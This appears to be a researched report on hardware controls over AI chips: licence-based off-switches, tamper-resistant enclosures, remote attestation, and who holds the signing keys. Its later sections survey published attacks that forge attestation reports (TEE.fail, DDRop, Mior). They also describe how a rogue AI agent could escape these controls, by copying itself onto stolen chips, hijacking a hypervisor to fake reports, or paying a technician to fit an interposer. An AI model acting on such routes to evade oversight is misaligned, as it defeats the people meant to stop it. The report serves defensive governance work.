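Petrie's design reverses the usual situation in computer security, where defenders have to protect every weak point and an attacker needs to find only one. An attacker who defeats a single block gains one working switch on a chip that is otherwise stopped. To use the chip, the attacker has to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the logic beside them, then do the same on every other chip.

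To unlock a chip, an attack must succeed on all 10,000 of its blocks, so it needs to be almost perfectly reliable. An attack that works on 99% of blocks and ruins the rest has a 0.99^10,000 chance of unlocking a chip, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. One that works on 99.99% of blocks would unlock 37% of chips.

This reasoning assumes that an attacker must defeat each block separately. Ten thousand copies of one circuit share its design errors, so an error that made one copy accept a forged licence would make them all accept it. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block on the same chip.

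Using so many blocks also creates a risk for legitimate owners. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that wrongly halted its logic, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one. Petrie expects chip makers to control this risk with the methods they already use for other circuits.

### Threats and countermeasures

Petrie lists threats to both the blocks and the system that issues licences. He proposes countermeasures but has not tested them on a chip.

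| What has to hold | How it could fail | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Each licence works once | A block accepts an old licence | Random nonces, or a counter in permanent memory |
| All work needs a licence | Some computations avoid the blocks | Check that several blocks control every path |
| The licence check runs correctly | Electrical or laser interference disrupts it | Many separate blocks, varied timing, and detectors that reset the allowance |
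| The circuit stays as built | Someone alters the finished chip | Put security logic next to essential logic, and add a physical enclosure |
| Secrets stay on the chip | Someone reads out a stored key | Store only public keys, or give each block a different secret |
| The factory builds the approved design | Someone adds a hidden change | Audit the design, and take apart a sample of chips |
| Nobody else can produce a valid signature | Someone breaks the algorithm | Use several algorithms, including quantum-resistant ones |
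| Only the authoriser can issue licences | Someone steals or destroys its keys | Divide control of the keys and keep backups |
| Licences reach legitimate owners | The network fails | Make licences last for days and arrange other routes |

Some of these countermeasures may weaken over time. Petrie notes that the features on advanced chips are smaller than the most common circuit-editing tools can resolve, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that such tools are becoming cheaper and more widely available. They add that as chips become more complex, it gets harder for an attacker to find the security circuits, but also for an inspector to find a hidden change.

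If someone had altered 1% of a large batch of chips, inspectors would need to take apart and destroy about 300 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. They would still have to recognise the change.

### Blocks that avoid random numbers, public keys or cryptography

Petrie sketches three other kinds of block, each of which does without something that might fail in the main design.

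Inspectors may find it hard to verify a random number generator, so a block can instead build its nonce from its own identity number and a counter. The block records the count in antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. Daily licences for five years would use 1,825 antifuses, so Petrie allows 2,000. But the high voltage comes from outside the block, and an attacker might cut it off to stop the counter.

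Blocks that don't use public keys would guard against a future quantum computer able to forge ECDSA signatures. Each block would share a secret 256-bit key with the authoriser and check licences using AES-256, a standard cipher. However, the chip would then contain secrets worth extracting, whereas the main design stores none.

A block can work without cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret random bits, and the authoriser keeps a copy. Each nonce specifies 50 positions, and a valid licence has to contain the bits at those positions. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, one a month plus some spare for restarts. These would expose at most 5,000 bits, half of the secret.

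Someone who had recorded every licence would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new one. The other 25 have 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible combinations. The block waits a second between attempts, so trying them all would take about 388 days. Success would give the attacker one month's licence for one block.

### A version in firmware

All the blocks described so far require new chips. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) earlier proposed a version that existing chips might receive through an update to their firmware, the low-level software that runs a device.

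In this design, a licence contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week's work for a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. When the chip starts up or has used its allowance, the firmware looks for a licence with that chip's identity number, a valid signature and a higher licence number than any it has used before. If it finds one, it records the licence number and starts counting down the cycles. Otherwise, the chip does no work.

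The chip must load only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, block a return to older versions, and have some permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie infers from Nvidia's documents that the H100 has all three security features. He estimated that a team could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that chips could be using it within a year. He estimated that a hardware version would take two to four years.

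Speed comes with weaker physical security. One firmware check protects the whole chip, so an owner who bypasses it also disables the off-switch. Petrie argued that doing this reliably on thousands of chips might still be expensive.

A mistake by the manufacturer can also undo the protection. If a signed release contains a flaw, any chip that can still load that release remains vulnerable. Nvidia had a related problem in March 2021, when it published a driver for developers that accidentally removed a limit on cryptocurrency mining from one of its graphics cards.

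Owners could also save up licences before a stop order, since these licences do not depend on a fresh nonce. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licences only after attestation, the hardware's signed report, shows that the chip has used its old ones. He also describes a variant in which the chip sends a new random request each time it starts.

Chips already in use present another difficulty, because an owner who means to defy the authority has no reason to install the update. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips, but neither would matter much to a smuggler.

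### A second processor that enforces rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a smaller computer through which the chip's data and instructions pass. This processor can check what the chip is doing and block work that breaks a rule.

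A security block treats all work alike, while flexHEG could, for example, let a chip do ordinary work freely and require a licence only for a very large training run. FlexHEG also has a dead man's switch for its own rules, in which the guarantee processor could require a signed firmware update about every three months and stop the chip if none arrived. Depending on the configuration, the power to approve updates could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of governments.

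The guarantee processor should encrypt any data that leaves the enclosure so that nobody can read or alter it on the way. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic with neighbouring chips would take computing equal to about 3% of the chip's own capacity. Encrypting its memory traffic as well would take a further 11%, which is a reason to put the memory inside the enclosure.

According to Ansari, security blocks have no single point of failure, but they are exposed across the chip's surface. A guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect physically, but an attacker only has to defeat that one processor. Ansari also notes that no published work has established how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic were routed through a guarantee processor.

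A cheaper option is to adapt the performance counters already in AI chips. Ansari considers this the weakest option against an attacker, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. They might be good enough for domestic rules that data-centre operators are willing to follow.

### Enclosures that show or resist a break-in

Petrie and Aarne suggest making the enclosure tamper-evident with seals and round-the-clock cameras, both of which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals were found to be breakable, but an owner would have to break the seals on many chips without getting caught, and video or a surprise inspection makes that harder.

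A tamper-responsive enclosure needs sensors that detect an intrusion in time to respond. One design runs a fine conductive mesh through the walls and constantly measures its electrical resistance, which changes if something cuts the mesh. Other designs measure how radio waves travel inside the enclosure. Additional sensors detect unusual temperatures, voltages or light.

How the enclosure should respond to tampering depends on what it protects. Erasing the keys is enough to keep data secret or to stop a chip from signing false reports. To stop the owner from using the chip at all, the enclosure has to disable it permanently, for instance by closing thousands of antifuses. In flexHEG, the circuits that do this protect the off-switch but are separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody, including an authority, can trigger them remotely.

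An active sensor needs battery power even while the chip is being stored or shipped. One alternative derives a key from small physical irregularities in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes the irregularities, and the key is lost. This needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to respond to some attacks. Losing the key also disables the chip only if the key protects something the chip needs, such as its firmware. If a manufacturer's employee leaked an unencrypted copy of that firmware, an attacker could use it on every chip.

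The main certification standard for such devices is FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for equipment that handles cryptographic keys. Accredited laboratories test the equipment, and American and Canadian agencies issue the certificates. Level 1 requires little physical protection. Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, and Level 3 also requires the device to respond when someone opens a cover or door. At Level 4, the device must detect penetration of its enclosure from any direction, erase its secrets in response, and cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures.

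In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 certificate, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of them, but thought a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

A strong enclosure does not protect against faults in the software inside it. In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, showed that they could get keys out of an IBM device without opening it, even though its hardware had the highest rating. They exploited a fault in the commands its software accepted.

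The certificate concerns the protection of keys, whereas an off-switch may need to disable a chip permanently. O'Gara and colleagues note that most research on tamper protection has dealt with small, low-power devices such as smart cards. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and a sealed box has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that blocks any straight path, or keeping a closed loop of coolant inside and transferring its heat at the wall.

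Sealing chips in also makes repairs difficult. A large enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design, but technicians cannot open it to replace a failed part without breaking the seal. Designers could include spare chips, at extra cost.

False alarms could be more expensive. Suppose each enclosure wrongly detects a break-in once in a hundred years. A data centre with 10,000 enclosures would then have about 100 false alarms a year, or two a week. If each alarm destroys the chip, the operator would lose two enclosures' worth of hardware every week, along with any interrupted work. Erasing only the keys would be cheaper, but would do less to stop a determined owner.

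### A defence mainly against unauthorised owners

Licensing mainly restricts people who hold chips without permission. A security block does not examine the program it allows to run, so an AI system that starts to do harm on a licensed chip can continue until the allowance runs out. A power switch would stop it sooner, provided someone can reach the switch.

Licensing could be more useful against an AI system that has copied itself onto stolen chips. Those chips would stop working without anyone having to find them, as long as neither the AI system nor its helpers could obtain licences. The copy could still run on any computer without a licensing mechanism, and Petrie and colleagues accept that a determined group will always be able to get access to some of these computers.

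FlexHEG can check more than whether a chip has permission to run, but it can only distinguish computations that differ technically. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches software for security holes. The hardware cannot detect whether the user intends to repair the holes or exploit them.

### How close these designs are to use

Security blocks and flexHEG are still proposals. In April 2026, Ansari classed both as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Researchers have built or simulated some related parts. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use, which could help check what the chip is doing but does not lock it.

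*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, goes further towards an off-switch. It presents a circuit that disables or slows the processor when it receives an authenticated message from an outside monitor. Forzani wrote the circuit in the kind of code engineers use to produce chip layouts, and verified it with two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit rejected repeated copies of old messages. It would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area and take about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond, to check a message.

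These figures support Petrie's view that the circuits can be small. But Forzani's design waits for a stop signal instead of requiring a licence, so it does not work if an owner blocks the signal. It also stores a secret key on the chip, and the tests did not involve a manufactured chip or a physical attack.

Chip makers have moved towards tracking chips rather than locking them. Nvidia said publicly in August 2025 that its chips do not and should not have kill switches. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

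On November 30, 2026, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to use location-tracking software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and estimates their location partly from how long messages take to travel. The system may reveal that a chip has gone missing, but it does not stop the chip from working.

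Even if a manufacturer adopted one of these designs now, existing chips would remain in use for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a manufacturer that started in December 2026 would finish the transition between 2030 and 2034. Ansari cites a separate estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use.

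Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG in large-scale use by 2027, in time for the biggest planned data centres, but by their own estimates redesigned chips can no longer meet that date. Add-on parts for existing servers, such as a replacement network card, might arrive sooner, but an attacker could separate them from the AI chip more easily. Older chips would still run without a licence after 2034, though they would be too slow to compete at the frontier.

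## Remote attestation: how a machine proves what it is running, and how the proof has failed

Before issuing a chip's next licence, a regulator may want evidence that the chip still runs the firmware that counted the last one. The chip's owner has to deliver this evidence, but may be the person who most wants to remove that firmware. Remote attestation addresses this problem by having the chip's hardware sign a report of the software it has loaded. The hardware signs with a key that the owner cannot read, so the owner can withhold the report but cannot alter it.

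*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how remote attestation works. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The document treats trust as a choice one party makes about a machine, and trustworthiness as a quality of the machine that can inform that choice. Attestation supplies evidence of trustworthiness, but somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

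### From power-on to a signed report

Suppose the regulator has approved firmware that contains an off-switch, and wants to know whether a distant server has loaded it.

1. The server powers on and runs a small program from read-only memory. This program and a private key inside the chip form the root of trust, on which every later check depends.
2. The read-only program computes the hash of the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) and records it in a protected register. Only then does it start the bootloader.
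3. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can do the same for the off-switch software. Engineers call this sequence measured boot.
4. The regulator's computer sends the server a nonce.
5. The server's hardware signs a report containing the nonce, the register's value and details such as the firmware version.
6. The regulator's computer checks that a genuine chip signed the report, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurements match the reference values, which are the measurements of the approved software.

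The register usually holds one running value instead of a list. If R is the current value and h is the hash of the next component, the hardware replaces R with H(R ‖ h), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Starting from zero, three components give:

H(H(H(0 ‖ h₁) ‖ h₂) ‖ h₃)

Software can add to this chain but cannot set the register to a value of its choice. A doctored operating system therefore can't remove its own hash, which the bootloader recorded before starting it. Loading the same components in a different order also changes the register's final value. Nothing measures the read-only program at the start of the chain, so the regulator has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that it is sound.

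Measured boot records what a machine loads but does not block any of it, so it has an effect only if somebody acts on the record, for instance by withholding a licence. Secure boot, on which Petrie's firmware licences depend, refuses firmware without the manufacturer's signature.

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be much older. A server that started in March can sign March's measurements in December with a new nonce. Birkholz and colleagues describe timestamps as an alternative, but many trusted execution environments have no reliable clock of their own. Birkholz and colleagues add that a machine's state can change immediately after any report, so a verifier can only limit how old the evidence is.

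### Who relies on whom

The IETF architecture gives each party a role:

| Role | What it does | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | The server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements of approved software | The firmware's developer |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with those measurements | The regulator's computer |
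| Relying party | Acts on the result | The office that issues licences |

A failure by the manufacturer can undermine all the other roles. If the manufacturer generates the chips' private keys on a factory computer and copies them in, anyone who steals the keys can forge evidence. A chip can instead generate its own private key and never release it, but the factory must then register the right public key for each chip.

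A manufacturer's endorsement usually covers a whole product line, so it shows that a chip is genuine but not whether the right party holds it. Birkholz and colleagues compare this with a company network, which should admit the company's own laptops and not every healthy laptop of the same make. They also note that someone with physical access to a device can attack it in more ways, so a verifier may choose to accept only particular devices in secure places.

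One use described in the IETF document resembles a dead man's switch. Some malicious software prevents a device from restarting so that its owner cannot install a repair. To counter this, a watchdog in protected hardware can force a restart unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results showing that the device is healthy. A supervised program can reset an ordinary watchdog timer itself, but resetting this one requires a verifier's approval.

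### A current AI chip with confidential computing

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs show how this works on AI hardware. Cloud companies rent out such chips with a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, can normally read everything inside them. A trusted execution environment prevents this by shielding code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield a whole "confidential" virtual machine. Intel's older SGX shields a single program in an area called an enclave.

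*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Nvidia extends the protection to the GPU. The GPU starts in a confidential state, and the hardware encrypts its links to the processor and to other GPUs. The customer collects two reports, one from Intel's hardware about the virtual machine and one from Nvidia's about the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the checks succeed. The cloud company should then be unable to read the model's weights, the prompts or the answers.

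The two reports do not cover the whole machine. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Nvidia's B300 lets several customers share one network of connections between GPUs, in groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. A customer can verify the virtual machine, the GPU's mode and the apparent health of the connections, but cannot yet get signed evidence of the software that manages those connections, its settings or the routing tables that determine which GPUs can communicate. That evidence would be important if authorities wanted to verify which chips are working together on a training run, or even limit their number, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest they could.

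*PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large AI models, runs on Intel TDX and Nvidia's H100. Its threat model includes an adversary who controls the host machine, but assumes that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware is sound and excludes denial of service. An operator can therefore still stop a confidential virtual machine by cutting its power or giving it no processor time. But attestation does not prevent an owner from blocking messages to an off-switch inside the machine, so that off-switch would still need to be a dead man's switch.

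### What a valid report leaves open

If the hardware is sound, a valid report proves that a genuine chip loaded a particular version of the firmware, including its off-switch and the policy that governs it. The report doesn't prove that the off-switch works, because a hash identifies a file without showing whether its code is correct. The Cambridge researchers who extracted keys from an IBM device in 2001 exploited a fault in its legitimate software, so the device would still have passed attestation. Engineers have proved that some small software components are isolated from each other, but most of the software on an AI server has no such proof.

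The measurements also describe the software as it was when the machine loaded it. If an AI agent finds a fault in the running operating system and takes control of it, the register does not change, so a new nonce only produces a new signature on the old value. Intel TDX has extra registers to which software can add measurements later, but compromised software can omit its own changes.

Each attestation report covers one machine. A company could attest 10,000 chips and keep another 2,000 in a building the authority doesn't know about. Unlike licensing, attestation does not stop the hidden chips from working, so an authority that relies on it also needs an independent count of chips, such as one based on sales records.

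A model's behaviour is harder to establish than its identity. Hardware can hash a model's weights, which lets a company show that it is serving the same model that evaluators tested. But matching weights do not show how the model will respond to untested prompts. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and instructions, which can change with every request.

### Leased models, private prompts and public logs

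In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated an off-switch protected in this way. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a custodian leasing a valuable model to a borrower, who runs it on their own computers. The model sits in an Intel SGX enclave, which is meant to hide the weights from the borrower, meter its use and contain an off-switch the borrower cannot remove.

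The demonstration used ordinary processors instead of GPUs, which limited its speed, and its developers acknowledged that some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Two years later, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could defeat SGX's attestation with less than $1,000 of equipment. The borrower has that access because they keep the machine in their own building.

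O'Gara and colleagues consider how a developer could use attestation to prove to governments and outside auditors how much computing a training run used, or to let auditors evaluate a model without seeing its weights. They warn that a careless design could also help governments spy on their citizens. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees attestation reports can use them to find machines with weak firmware.

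Companies already use trusted execution environments for private inference, in which the server's operator cannot read the prompts that users send to a model. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) lists Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for this purpose.

A user who receives a hash still needs to know what software it stands for. For Private Cloud Compute, a service announced in 2024, Apple publishes its server software and records the hashes in a public log. An iPhone sends its request only to servers that attest to running software in the log. Apple therefore cannot use a special version for one user's requests without leaving a public trace.

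Logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, with a hash at the top that depends on every entry. Changing or removing an old entry would change the top hash, which outsiders can compare with a copy they saved earlier. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Somebody could use the log to find a version of approved firmware that lacks its off-switch, but only by examining the software behind each entry.

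### Cheap devices on the memory bus

Trusted execution environments on servers encrypt the data in memory, which sits on separate modules beside the processor. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel raised the amount of memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, but gave up some earlier protections to do so. The same data at the same place in memory now always produces the same encrypted text. The processor also cannot guarantee freshness, meaning that it cannot tell whether the data it reads is current or an old copy.

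From autumn 2025, academic researchers exploited these gaps with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between the processor and a memory module. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

| Attack | Products | Memory type | Equipment cost | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | About $50 | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory |
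| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of the attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of Intel's attestation key and of data on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 | Freshness of memory, and the accuracy of TDX reports |

Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel (2025) acknowledged that both could expose SGX's attestation keys. TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed in October 2025, extended the problem to the DDR5 memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign any report, including reports for machines with no protection. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and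 the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forged report with nonsensical measurements still received Intel's highest rating.

TEE.fail also defeated checks on Nvidia's GPUs, although it did not extract a GPU's key. Chuang and colleagues passed off a genuine GPU report from another computer as coming from their own, and ran AI software without protection while passing the checks. This worked because the connection between the GPU and the virtual machine depended on Intel's report, which they could now forge.

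The 2026 successor, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), is in some ways more serious. The team built a board that makes the processor read old data as if it were new. An attacker can install the board within minutes and carry out the rest of the attack in software. In Intel TDX's default mode, the team could read another customer's protected memory. Even in TDX's stronger mode, they could make a virtual machine with a back door produce a valid report describing a trusted one. The report's signature is genuine and the attestation key never leaks, so cancelling stolen keys would not solve the problem.

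*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes DDRop as the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Earlier attacks of this kind could only read data. The researchers demonstrated forged attestation only on TDX, but their device also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks are outside their threat models. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on the two earlier attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no countermeasures, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on another physical attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current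 processors with an update.

The vendors' position is consistent, because they designed these products for data centres whose operators keep attackers away from the machines. But Chuang and colleagues found that many customers use the products so that they don't have to trust the operator. Some cryptocurrency networks, for example, admit any computer that presents a valid report, wherever it is. An authority that relied on attestation from a company or state it did not trust would make the same mistake.

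Chip makers can design chips to resist physical attack. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, which TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* describes as protected against sophisticated physical attacks. But these chips are made for embedded devices and can't replace the server processors that these researchers attacked.

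### Forged reports without a visit

*Mior* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes a software-only attack, also called Mior, that forges AMD's attestation reports without an interposer. The attacker must control the server's hypervisor and its BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, and the server must contain an add-on device such as a graphics card. AMD's design is supposed to withstand a malicious hypervisor and BIOS, so the attack falls within the company's threat model.

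The failure occurs during server start-up, when part of the hardware's memory protection does not take effect even though the start-up checks report success. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers could read and change a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they made a malicious virtual machine's attestation report describe a harmless one. They tested only one processor, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, and think two older generations may also be vulnerable.

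AMD is repairing this fault. It lists a security firmware update dated August 12 and planned to give server makers a further update in December 2026. Server owners then have to install the updates those makers release. But two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked, had corrupted the same protection during start-up, and the fix for Fabricked did not remove Mior, which is a separate flaw.

A genuine report can also describe the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. An attacker can make a user verify a legitimate server and then send data to a malicious one. The researchers examined seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects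 Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product of the company Edgeless Systems. A server with an off-switch could likewise supply the reports for a server without one.

TDXRay threatens the secrecy of prompts, but not attestation. Hornetz and colleagues showed that a malicious hypervisor could reconstruct users' prompts to two language models by observing how the CPU accessed memory, without breaking the encryption. The leak occurs while the CPU prepares the text, so shielding the GPU does not help. Intel excludes this type of leak from its threat model too.

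### Attestation against an AI agent and against an owner

An AI agent with no physical access cannot install an interposer itself, but it could ask or pay a person to do so. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers listed data-centre technicians and rogue cloud employees among those with suitable access. Recruiting someone takes time, however, and gives people a chance to notice.

Software attacks are a more direct danger. AI servers normally contain GPUs, so an agent that took over a vulnerable AMD server's hypervisor and BIOS would probably have everything Mior requires. The models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network did original security research to get in, so an agent might one day gain that much control. Until owners install AMD's updates, a verifier has less reason to trust reports from those servers.

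An agent running inside the confidential virtual machine may not need to forge a report. It can exploit a fault in the approved software after the measurement, and the report will still look correct. The cloud company may also find the takeover harder to notice, because it cannot see inside the virtual machine. Attestation is better at revealing replaced firmware after a restart than at revealing an intruder in a running system.

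Attestation on current server processors offers little protection by itself against an owner who holds the machines. Such an owner can work in private for months and doesn't need to hide an interposer from anyone on site. Petrie's threat model involves a secret project with a billion dollars and at least 10,000 chips. At eight chips per server, fitting a DDRop board to all 1,250 servers would cost about $200,000 in parts, or 0.02% of the budget. The owner might not even need all those boards, since one key stolen with the TEE.fail method can sign reports about many machines.

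Chuang and colleagues describe two responses that some cryptocurrency networks are adopting. One is to check that a processor is in a known cloud data centre. The other is to accept reports only from individually listed processors in secure buildings, much as Birkholz and colleagues had suggested. Both rely on trusting whoever guards the building. Such trust may be reasonable for a large cloud company supervised by a regulator, but these checks are much less useful if the guards work for the state that wants to break the rules. In that case, attestation needs either inspectors or a tamper-resistant enclosure.

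### Signatures that age

Even perfect hardware would depend on signatures that nobody can forge, and methods of forging them improve over time. A root of trust often can't switch to a new signature method through an update, as laptop software can, because its first program is in read-only memory and its keys are fixed in the silicon. Its designers therefore have to choose a method that will stay secure for as long as anyone relies on the chip.

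Intel, AMD and Nvidia currently sign attestation reports with ECDSA, whose signatures a large enough quantum computer could forge. In 2024 the US standards institute NIST published two general-purpose signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, designed to resist such computers. The National Security Agency wants US national-security systems to use only quantum-resistant signatures for firmware by 2030.

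The new signatures are larger, at 3,309 bytes for a common version of ML-DSA compared with 64 for the usual form of ECDSA, so small circuits need more memory and logic to check them. A chip could support both methods and require a valid signature from each, which would protect it if one method failed.

Ordinary computers can threaten signatures too. RSA, an older method, relies on the difficulty of factoring the very large number in a public key, because anyone who factors it can work out the private key. In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, a test number of 829 bits. Keys of 1024 bits, once common, are harder to break, but their safety margin is shrinking.

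Current AI chips do not use 1024-bit RSA keys for attestation, and US standards ruled out keys of that size for new government signatures after 2013. The danger is to old equipment that cannot switch to another kind of key, and to newer systems that still accept that equipment's signatures.

An earlier failure shows how hard replacement can be. In 2017 researchers found that security chips from Infineon, including some that computers use for attestation, generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern. They estimated that working out a 1024-bit private key would cost less than $100. New firmware could stop many of the chips from making more weak keys but could not strengthen keys already in use. Estonia, whose identity cards contained the chips, had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 cards.

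## Who holds the keys: misuse of the switch, objections and laws

Estonia suspended the certificates on 760,000 identity cards to protect the people who held them. But an authority that can disable so many devices at once can also do it by mistake, under political pressure or for its own advantage. An authoriser that issued licences for AI chips would have similar power over the chips' owners. The better the chips resist tampering, the less the owners can do if the authoriser abuses its power or loses control of its keys.

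Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, suggesting only a domestic regulator or countries in an international agreement. He wants to prevent anyone from using the security blocks to stop legitimate work.

### Stolen, destroyed and shared keys

Petrie's main design makes it hard to recover if someone steals the authoriser's private key. The matching public key is fixed in each chip's wiring to stop an owner from replacing it, which also stops the authoriser from replacing it after a theft. A chip that relied on that key alone would accept the thief's licences for as long as it worked.

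Petrie suggests keeping the keys in hardware security modules, certified devices that sign messages without revealing the key. He would also give each batch of chips its own key, though this helps little if all the keys are kept in one vault. If a million chips were divided into 100 batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them. That many chips would still be enough for the secret project in his threat model, if the project could obtain a whole batch.

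If someone destroys every copy of the keys, the chips keep working until their allowances run out and then stop permanently, because nobody can sign another licence. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several distant places, although each backup is one more copy to guard.

He also recommends requiring several independent parties to sign, so that one stolen key is not enough. The number of signatures required matters a great deal. Suppose five parties hold one key each, and in any year thieves have a 1% chance of stealing a given key and its holder has a 1% chance of losing it.

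| Signatures a chip requires | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that lost keys stop every chip |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single authoriser | 1% | 1% |
| All five | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| Any three of the five | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Any one of the five | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |

These figures assume that the thefts and losses are independent, which they would not be if all five parties used the same faulty signing software. Five offices of one government would also probably all obey the same improper order.

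A holder who refuses to sign has the same effect on a chip as one who has lost the key, so if a chip needs all five signatures, any one holder can stop it.

Licences that last for days give operators time to deal with a network failure, but they would not help after a regional blackout. Chips in Petrie's main design lose their allowance when the power goes off, so every affected chip would need a new licence before it could work again, possibly while the network was still down.

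### Refusing a licence to a legitimate owner

A government that licensed individual chips could refuse a licence to a political opponent or a foreign competitor, whose chips would then stop working just as a smuggler's would. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, accept that such licences would give governments substantially more power over users, and that governments could abuse it.

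They still see a use for these licences. If a state reported that some of its chips had gone missing, other states could not tell whether it had lost them or hidden them. Verifiably refusing licences to those chips would help restore confidence.

Aarne and Petrie suggest several limits on the authority's power:

- A chip could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so all of them would have to refuse before it stopped. As the last row of the table shows, this makes theft easier, and one complicit state could keep a dangerous project running.
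- A chip could check that it is near an approved server and lock itself if it is not. The server's owner could then control where chips work but could not single out one user's chips.
- Chips could always allow some computing, such as any work on a small cluster with a slow outside connection, or programs that an authority has irrevocably approved. But an irrevocable approval would also protect a model that later proved dangerous.
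- States could publicly commit to using the system only against genuine threats to international security, and write that commitment into their laws or constitutions. This helps only where courts can enforce it.

They would also keep enforcement to specialised AI chips and leave people's personal devices alone.

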